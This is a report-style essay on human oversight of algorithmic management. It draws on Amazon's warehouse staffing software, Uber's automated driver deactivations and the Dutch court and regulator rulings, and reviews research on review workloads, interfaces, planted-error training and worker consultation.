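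The managers' private spreadsheets would be better evidence than more interviews. If they contain dated predictions, Amazon could compare each one with its own forecast and with the volume that arrived. Similar records let Kesavan and colleagues test whether car-parts buyers had information that their software lacked. The comparison would test only forecasts, not whether a productivity rate rewards the right work. Managers would also have to hand over spreadsheets they had kept secret, which they are unlikely to do while they can be reprimanded for asking two or three questions in a meeting.

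## Two documented cases: Amazon's staffing software and Uber's driver dismissals

Amazon's managers in Poland hid their corrections, but some managers in the US asked engineers to switch the software off. Business Insider reported the US dispute in June and July 2026, using internal planning documents and Slack messages, and other outlets repeated its reporting. Uber told a Dutch court that people had reviewed its decisions to dismiss drivers for fraud, but it could not show that the review was substantive.

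### Recalculating the warehouse every three minutes

HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, a Spanish account of the July report, describes three of Amazon's staffing tools. Doplers calculates how many people a site needs, Full Facility Load Balancing recommends moving workers between areas, and Right Link Station automatically records what support staff are doing.

Full Facility Load Balancing uses package volumes, forecasts and other operating data to work out where the site has too many or too few people. It repeats the calculation about every three minutes, or 200 times in a ten-hour shift, and flags workers to move. Amazon hoped to reduce idle time, according to Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*, a Swedish account of the June report. The company's analysts had found that warehouses lost a lot of working time when people stood at stations where there was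 temporarily no work. They saw particular scope for savings among the workers who load packages into carts and containers.

The documents projected savings of $193 million and nearly 7 million working hours a year, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). That is about $28 an hour, so Amazon may have multiplied the hours saved by the hourly cost of labour. If so, the projection leaves out the cost of any packages that ship late because the software moved the wrong people.

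Amazon called the figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models, not real productivity. That is a fair objection to quoting them as results, but it also weakens the case for making managers obey the software, since the projected savings were the main reason for it.

### What the managers objected to

Some managers complained that the software recommended removing staff after a brief dip in volume, even though the work might return within minutes. Others said it took people away from urgent areas, or left some with nothing to do while different systems synchronised. One said its decisions sent packages round the warehouse several times before anyone processed them.

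Suppose a jam upstream halves the flow of packages to an area with ten workers, and the software recommends sending five of them to a busier area five minutes' walk away. Walking there and back would take a total of 50 minutes of the five workers' time. Leaving them where they are would waste 30 minutes if the jam clears after six minutes, and 150 if it lasts half an hour. The move saves time only if the jam lasts more than ten minutes, and a manager who can see a technician finishing the repair can judge that better than software that only counts packages.

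Another manager asked on Slack whether the software understood that a tall, heavy man called Henry was much better at "chasing" packages than a small woman of 67 called Henrietta. A manager who has watched both of them work may know that Henry is better. But the message treats age and size as evidence of ability, and software that did the same could discriminate against older workers.

Most of these complaints describe software that fails at its own goal of saving labour, because it wastes hours by moving people at the wrong moment. The complaint about urgent areas may reflect a problem with the goal itself. If the software treats an idle hour as equally wasteful everywhere, it could save labour as designed and still delay the packages that Amazon most wants to deliver on time.

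### Why Amazon planned to enforce the recommendations

Shortly after one pilot began, a manager asked for the system to be turned off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to disable enforcement temporarily, according to Newmoney's *Amazon*, a Greek account. At least one site had therefore already tried enforcement, and a manager could still get it lifted by sending a message.

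Amazon's planners wanted to make overriding the software harder. They wrote that recommendations were necessary but not sufficient, because manual changes and old habits undermined even the best models. Another planning document called enforcement "our highest-leverage mechanism" and set "hard enforcement" as the goal for 2026, as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026). The plans also included targets for fewer manual interventions, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026). Such targets penalise good and bad overrides equally.

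The planners also argued that nobody could meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. They were partly right, because if the software recommends moving five people and the manager keeps them, Amazon cannot observe how much they would have packed elsewhere. But Amazon can check the forecast behind the recommendation by counting the packages that arrive. To test the moves themselves, it could enforce a random share of them, much as Zalando blocked managers' discounts for randomly chosen products. If it enforced all of them, it could not compare the results with those of managers' own decisions.

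Amazon said that the premise of the July report was wrong. It said it was testing the tools at a small number of American sites, managers still made the final staffing decisions, and the quotations came from an early planning document. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology site, Amazon also said that the document recorded isolated observations from the pilot and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent. Dagens PS, however, reported a plan to install the system in all of Amazon's robotic fulfilment centres in North America during the year. Both accounts could be accurate, since Amazon could run a small pilot while planning a large rollout, and could let managers decide now while planning to restrict them later. The published accounts, which run to August 2026, do not show whether Amazon reached its goal of hard enforcement.

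### Local knowledge or guarding one's own staff

The managers' messages support two explanations of the overrides. According to IT之家, some managers thought the work needed more people than the software recommended, while others wanted to keep staff in their own areas to protect those areas' productivity. Managers acting for the first reason are using local knowledge, while those acting for the second may be helping their own areas at the site's expense.

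Suppose five workers could each handle 60 packages an hour in a busy area but only 20 where they are. If their manager overrides the software and keeps them for an hour, the site handles 200 fewer packages. The override would still look successful in her own results, because her area handles 100 more packages than it would without them.

IT之家 also reports that Amazon's documents described overstaffing at some warehouses and "hidden hours", which managers created by editing time records. One American worker similarly told researchers that managers moved hours into other categories. Spare workers normally lower an area's output per hour, but a manager who hides their hours can keep the workers and still show a good rate. This looks like self-protection, although a manager who needed the extra workers might also hide their hours if she expected her superiors to refuse to approve them.

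To tell these explanations apart, Amazon would need a record of each rejected move, how much work then arrived in both areas, and the site's total output. It could first compare managers asked to give up workers with those due to receive them. Managers acting on their knowledge of the floor should sometimes turn down extra workers. If they almost never do that but often refuse to let workers go, they are probably guarding their staff.

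Amazon could then compare what happened after managers refused to release workers with what happened after they let them go. If work picked up within ten minutes in 70% of cases in both groups, the refusals would show no skill at telling a short lull from a long one.

Amazon could run a stronger test by enforcing a random share of the moves and comparing how many packages the whole site shipped on time. It would first need accurate time records, because hidden hours would distort the measured effect of every move. The published accounts contain complaints and plans but none of these figures, so they cannot show which explanation fits more of the overrides.

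### Who reviewed Uber's fraud flags

Uber's fraud software applied dozens of rules to drivers' behaviour. According to WageIndicator's case summary *March 2021*, when the software flagged a driver, the case went to an "operational risk" team, where two employees had to agree before Uber permanently deactivated the account and ended the driver's work for the company.

The reviewers worked in Kraków and were not the drivers' line managers. They did not run a team or answer for its daily results, and they did not share a workplace with the drivers where they could learn why someone had a bad week. The case is therefore only indirect evidence about line managers, although a manager who approves dismissals remotely may be in a similar position.

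Uber's written procedure was strong. Its internal rules told reviewers to analyse facts beyond the software's output before confirming fraud, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case. Requiring two people to agree can also prevent many errors. Suppose each reviewer would recognise 70% of the innocent drivers whom the software flags. If they judge independently, both will miss only 9% of those drivers (0.3 × 0.3). The figure stays at 30% if the second reviewer copies the first, and it could stay close to 30% if both read the same incomplete file.

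### Why the court was not satisfied

In March 2021, a lower court accepted that people had made Uber's decisions to dismiss drivers. Four drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for three of them, holding that Uber had dismissed them solely by automated means, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR.

Uber said that the team had investigated every case by hand. But it did not explain how the reviewers had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. It concluded that Uber had not shown that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation quoted by TaxiPoint,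 a taxi trade publication.

The fourth driver lost this part of the case. Nobody disputed Uber's statement that it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and the court considered that enough to make real human involvement plausible.

The ruling was about what Uber could prove, and the reviewers may have read every file carefully without leaving a useful record. The court did not have to decide whether the drivers had committed fraud. Uber might have had a stronger defence if it had logged how long each review took, what the reviewers looked at beyond the software's output, and how many flagged drivers they cleared. If a team clears none of 1,000 flagged drivers, either the software is nearly perfect or the reviewers are missing its mistakes. Clearing 150 would show that the reviewers sometimes disagreed with the software, though not that they cleared the right people.

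An interview is imperfect evidence too, because a reviewer can make up her mind before she calls. But it can reveal facts that the driver knows and she doesn't. For example, Uber's systems treated unnecessary detours as a possible sign of fraud. A reviewer in Kraków who sees only a longer route may not know that the police had closed the direct one until the driver tells her.

### Fines and further claims

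The court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding all information about the automated decisions from the three drivers. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, notes that in three judgments that day the court largely granted drivers' requests that Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, explain how their algorithms worked.

Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties over two dismissed drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*. Uber again cited trade secrets and said human teams had reviewed the decisions.

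In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over different decisions, made between 2018 and 2022. Uber had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers for low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found no human intervention in these decisions. CNIL, the French data protection authority, had passed on a complaint representing more than 170 drivers.

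Uber said its fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The regulator told Engadget that Uber has appealed (*Uber hit with a nearly $1 billion fine for automatically deactivating drivers*).

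Even a careful review comes late if the software has already suspended the driver. A driver who misses work on Friday and Saturday night while waiting for a reviewer loses that income whatever the reviewer decides.

Software that wrongly flags an honest driver for fraud has made an error. But it can calculate an average rating correctly and still remove a good driver, since passengers may also give low marks because of traffic, high fares or prejudice. A reviewer who only rechecked the average would not find this problem.

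Another collective action concerns decisions that have no reviewer. According to the case register of Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary, the foundation WIE International alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 by automatically setting drivers' pay and allocating their trips. These are allegations, not findings.

### Comparing the two cases

| | Amazon's warehouse managers | Uber's risk reviewers |
|---|---|---|
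| Authority | Could keep workers in place and ask engineers to lift enforcement | Two had to agree to a permanent fraud deactivation |
| Time | New calculations about every three minutes | Unknown |
| Information | Could see the floor, perhaps not the whole site | Had a file, and an undisputed interview in one of four cases |
| Incentive | Some wanted to protect their own area's productivity | Unknown |

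Formal authority does not explain the difference, because Uber's reviewers had, if anything, more of it. Either reviewer could stop a permanent deactivation by disagreeing. Amazon's managers also had practical control, since they were on the floor with the people the software had selected to be moved. Planners could reduce that control by changing the software, but managers would still know things about the floor that were not in the software.

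Information probably mattered more than time. An Amazon manager who saw the conveyor restart had a reason to reject the staffing software's recommendation. Uber's reviewers would often have needed to contact the driver to find such a reason. More time would have helped them only if they used it to gather new facts.

Incentives may also have pushed Amazon's managers and Uber's reviewers in opposite directions. An Amazon manager who gave up workers made her own area worse off, while another area benefited. At Uber, fear of blame for clearing a fraudulent driver could have encouraged reviewers to confirm flags, but the judgment contains no evidence about how Uber assessed or paid them.

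Two cases cannot show how common either failure is. The Amazon case became public through leaked documents and the Uber case through a lawsuit, and both routes are more likely to expose conflict than oversight that works. Journalists have little reason to write about a warehouse where managers reject the software's few bad staffing decisions and accept the rest, and drivers have no reason to sue if a careful reviewer clears them. The Amazon reports do not show what share of managers overrode the software, and the Uber judgment covers four drivers.

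No one in either case measured how often the people or the software were right. Most of the Amazon managers' overrides may have improved staffing, and most of the fraud cases that Uber's reviewers confirmed may have been genuine.

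## Tests of training, interfaces, workload and consultation

Uber's reviewers had authority but apparently little information, while some of Amazon's managers had good information and a reason to misuse it. A training course would have solved neither problem. Gaube and colleagues make the same point more generally in a framework that came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They argue that oversight depends on three kinds of factor, which an organisation has to design together: human factors, such as knowledge, skill and motivation; technical factors, such as the system's reliability and the screen people use to monitor it; and organisational factors, such as time, resources and clear responsibilities.

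Specialists synthesized the framework, and the evidence for its parts comes from separate studies. On human factors, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes made mistakes without visible signs of failure. Participants who missed these mistakes were often very confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a mistake but misread it.

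The best evidence on technical factors is a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Participants checked labels an AI system had suggested and corrected fewer of its errors when correcting them took extra effort. A rota program that lets managers accept a shift with one click but makes them use six to change it may therefore discourage good overrides.

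*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when the system is usually reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own work. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had little incentive to review the advice properly.

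None of these studies tests whether improving all three factors together works better than improving one. In *Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight*, Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr (2025) compared algorithmic management with and without an overseer. Their preliminary results suggest that oversight can improve decisions and workers' trust, but the comparison does not show what support an overseer needs.

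### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Researchers have fairly thoroughly tested the remedy of letting software decide the cases it is sure about and sending people the rest. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) paid people online to judge whether statements were true, with help from the language model GPT-4o. They first measured how often people were right when shown the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. If that estimate is *x*, and the AI's estimates are accurate on average, the AI deciding alone will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. It should decide alone whenever that probability is higher than the person's accuracy.

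For example, suppose the AI estimates a 95% chance that a statement is false, and people who see this estimate are right 90% of the time. The AI should decide. If it estimates only a 60% chance and people are right 70% of the time, a person should decide.

The researchers then tested five policies. Their preregistered plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), was for 2,000 participants to each judge eight statements under every policy.

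| Cases where the AI is confident | Other cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides | Person decides, seeing the AI's estimate | Most accurate |
| Software decides | Person decides alone | No detectable difference from the most accurate |
| Person decides, seeing the AI's estimate | Person decides, seeing the AI's estimate | Best policy without automation |
| Person decides, seeing a signal with three levels | Person decides, seeing a signal with three levels | No detectable difference from showing the full estimate |
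| Person decides alone | Person decides alone | Significantly worse than showing the estimate |

Once the software had handled the clear cases, its advice on the others added almost nothing. People gave the AI's advice too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, as Athey and colleagues' theory predicts, but the resulting loss was small. An earlier experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz led to a similar recommendation that a firm should give each case either to a person or to AI, and rarely to a person with AI advice.

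The benefit also depends on how good the software is. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still send people a substantial share of cases, though far fewer than before, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. However, statements in a fact-checking test have known answers, and the people checking them don't have fresh local knowledge, such as news of a street market, to draw on.

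People may also judge the doubtful cases poorly, as they did in the experiment on hard questions, so a firm should test its own managers first. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a way to set the rule for which answers can skip review, based on experts' judgements of a sample of the system's answers. The method guarantees, with a probability the firm chooses in advance, that the rule meets the experts' quality standard. Judging 300 answers at three minutes each would take 15 hours before the system starts work. The firm would have to repeat this if the cases changed much, or if the experts' standard no longer matched its strategy.

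*When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) points out that an AI system tends to repeat the same error across cases, so a fault can recur many times in cases nobody reviews. The study tested its method of selecting cases for review with a statistical stand-in for human reviewers. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on public services, also examined which outputs reach reviewers but did not test what reviewers do with them.

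Randomly checking some of the remaining cases would reduce the danger. Suppose the invented shop's software drafts 250 shifts a week and marks 25 as doubtful. If each check takes three minutes, the manager spends 75 minutes on the marked shifts and another 30 on ten random shifts from the other 225. If one fault affected a tenth of the unmarked shifts, her ten checks would include at least one affected shift in about 65% of weeks, though she would still have to recognise the fault.

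### Practising on known mistakes

A manager who has not seen an error for months may stop looking for errors. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people detected more of a system's failures when it failed more often, although they still detected fewer than people doing the task by hand. Planting errors could keep a manager alert even if the real system rarely fails. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slipping such cases into the normal flow of approvals to see whether reviewers catch them, but neither work tests its recommendation.

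Researchers can at least use planted errors to measure how well people catch mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. If a manager reviewed 1,000 decisions at these rates, and 50 were wrong, she would object to 22 bad decisions and 95 good ones. The experts rarely changed their own ratings, even after noticing a problem with the AI's.

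The closest thing to training is a classroom study, *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), in which researchers made student-designed chatbots give fluent but wrong answers whenever the students' instructions were poor. They did not warn the students, and the false answers stopped once the instructions improved. There seems to be no published trial of similar training with line managers.

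In the invented shop, head office could plant five bad shifts in each week's draft, such as one for an employee who is on holiday, and remove any the manager missed before the rota is published. At three minutes each, they would take her 15 minutes a week, plus somebody's time to prepare them. Estimating her catch rate to within ten percentage points would take about 95 planted errors, or 19 weeks. Head office should also count the good shifts she changes, because she could catch every planted error by changing every shift.

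This exercise would train her to find shifts that miss the system's target, because whoever plants an error has to decide the right answer beforehand. To practise recognising a bad target, she would need different material, such as past rotas that met every limit but still left customers without help.

Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest that managers could also be trained to weigh a system's estimate against their own knowledge. Moehring called weighing the two "a hard task" in an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, and suggested instead building AI that concentrates on information people are not already using. A rota system designed this way might leave local events to the manager and look for slow changes in demand that she would miss.

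### Caps, written reasons and feedback

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer, set separately for cases of different risk. If the queue exceeds it, the firm must slow the system down, pause less important AI agents or add reviewers. If the shop's manager had five hours a week for reviews and needed three minutes for each, her limit would be 100 cases. If the system sent her 150, it would have to hold back 50, or someone else would have to spend two and a half hours reviewing them. The cap lets her superiors see that she is short of time, when they could otherwise assume that she had read everything. It is a recommendation, and the evidence that overloaded people miss more errors does not show where the limit should be.

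Requiring written reasons takes fewer resources but could make oversight worse. Many firms would ask for a reason only when a manager overrides the system. That makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, and the experiment with 2,784 people suggests that the manager would correct fewer errors as a result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking for a reason whether the manager agrees or overrides. Doing so for all 250 shifts at 30 seconds each would take more than two hours, and the manager would probably start pasting in the same sentence. The software could instead pick 25 shifts at random before she decides and ask for a reason whatever her decision, which would take about 12 minutes.

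The same work recommends that overseers form their own judgement before they see the system's. This might stop a manager from copying the system's answer, but Agarwal and colleagues found that people trusted their own information too much, and committing to an answer first could make that worse. Judging first also means doing the work twice. For practice, a manager could reasonably draft one day's rota herself each week before opening the system's version. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly suggests reserving some decisions for people so that they keep their skills.

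Some indirect evidence supports giving managers feedback on their overrides. Managers in an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues became more willing to use an algorithm after learning how well they had hired, and Zara's managers followed more price recommendations after the company improved the revenue figures on their screens. Both results are about whether managers follow the algorithm, which they can do more often without getting better at choosing when to override it.

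Feedback on customer forecasts would be easy to arrange. The software could store its own forecast, the manager's correction and the actual door count, and show her all three on Monday morning in a report that takes ten minutes to read. After a few months she might learn that she predicts the effect of street markets well but misjudges the effect of rain. One shop's sales vary too much to show whether adding a fourth staff member on a quiet Saturday was worthwhile, so head office would have to pool results from many shops. It would also have to measure whether customers got advice, as well as what they bought.

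### Twelve people checking an AI's marks

Interfaces have received more attention, although researchers have mostly studied how overseers experience them. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 people who had marked student work before, half of them computer science students and half psychology researchers. Each participant had a printed sample solution and 20 minutes to check the marks that an AI model had given to 82 answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Afterwards they discussed how it had gone, and in a second session each group built a paper model of a better screen.

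Most participants began re-marking everything themselves, which they found slow and frustrating. One group said the layout revived old habits because it looked like an ordinary pile of exams. On reflection, participants preferred to check only selected answers, such as those with zero or full marks, those where the AI was least confident and those where a student had narrowly failed. Some looked for marks that students had not earned, while one participant thought generous marks did no harm and looked for students whom the AI had failed unfairly.

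Several groups designed screens to stop people from redoing the AI's work. Two left out the button for accepting each mark, and one of these also separated finding errors from correcting them. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on job satisfaction to produce 12 design considerations. According to that research, work should be stimulating, tolerable and possible to master, and should give people some autonomy and connection with others. Nobody tested whether the paper screens helped people find more errors.

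### Eight tutors over three months

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) later put some of these ideas into use. It followed eight tutors on a university statistics course whose 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. At that minimum, the tutors would read 480 conversations in 12 weeks, while the students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant. The researchers attended weekly meetings, ran workshops after six and 12 weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

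By the first workshop, the tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. In week nine the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, receive feedback on their comments and send messages to students. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to rewrite the assistant's instructions once, mainly to make it explain less background and give away less in its hints.

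The tutors liked the filter, which let them choose what to read, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. Between the two workshops, the sense of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. But seven rated their connection with other people the same or lower, possibly because the sharing page had shown them what was missing. The tutors were also still unsure whether their comments mattered, because the assistant had changed only once.

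The study covered eight people and three weeks of use, with no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effects of the new screen from those of practice or the approaching end of term. It also did not measure whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's errors. Managers who find reviews less boring may do them better, but that remains to be tested.

The most useful result is that the tutors noticed they were giving contradictory comments and asked for a common standard. One saw a problem in one chat and then its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that a screen can display a standard and help people discuss it, but someone has to decide what the assistant should do and take responsibility for the decision. Otherwise, whoever happens to be reading the conversation makes the choice. Even with a better screen for the rota system, the shop's manager would be in the same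 position if nobody had decided how much advice customers should get.

### Getting a target changed

Most of these remedies help a manager spot or correct a bad decision. An OECD experiment on consultation comes closest to testing a change in what a system aims for. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) had employees of three German manufacturing firms use a simulated algorithmic management system, which she altered in ways that affected productivity and the quality of the work. Workers, managers and representatives of the works council, the body that employees elect to deal with management, then discussed how the system should be designed.

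The participants agreed on a design that they believed would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs. This shows that such an agreement is possible, at least in firms where consultation is already customary. Whether the gains would last is unclear, because the participants judged the design themselves and the system was a simulation. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more people, in other industries and countries.

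When managers become involved probably matters too. Krzywdzinski divides the introduction of algorithmic management into three phases, in which a company sets goals, produces data and uses the data. A manager who first sees the system when it starts publishing rotas joins in the third phase, after others have set the goals.

To reopen the question later, she needs access to what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which people look at combined results over days or weeks and can redesign the system or change the task around it. They distinguish it from real-time oversight, which corrects single decisions, and from compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. However, they define oversight as reducing risks and judge it by the harm it prevents, so a firm would have to add the commercial question of whether the target still serves its strategy.

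The invented shop could have a simple route for revising the target. Once a month, the manager spends half an hour listing the overrides that made her labour report worse but that she would make again, along with what she saw customers do. A named person at head office with authority over the system's settings compares the lists from all the shops and has to reply within a month. If 30 of 50 managers keep adding a fourth person on quiet Saturdays, head office can try a higher minimum staffing level in a random half of the shops. None of the studies described here tests such a route.

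It would take 50 managers a total of 25 hours a month, plus perhaps two days of head office's time. The person at head office would also need to know what the owners currently want. The managers might all prefer a fourth person because Saturdays are easier with one, but their agreement would not settle whether the shop should compete on service or on price.
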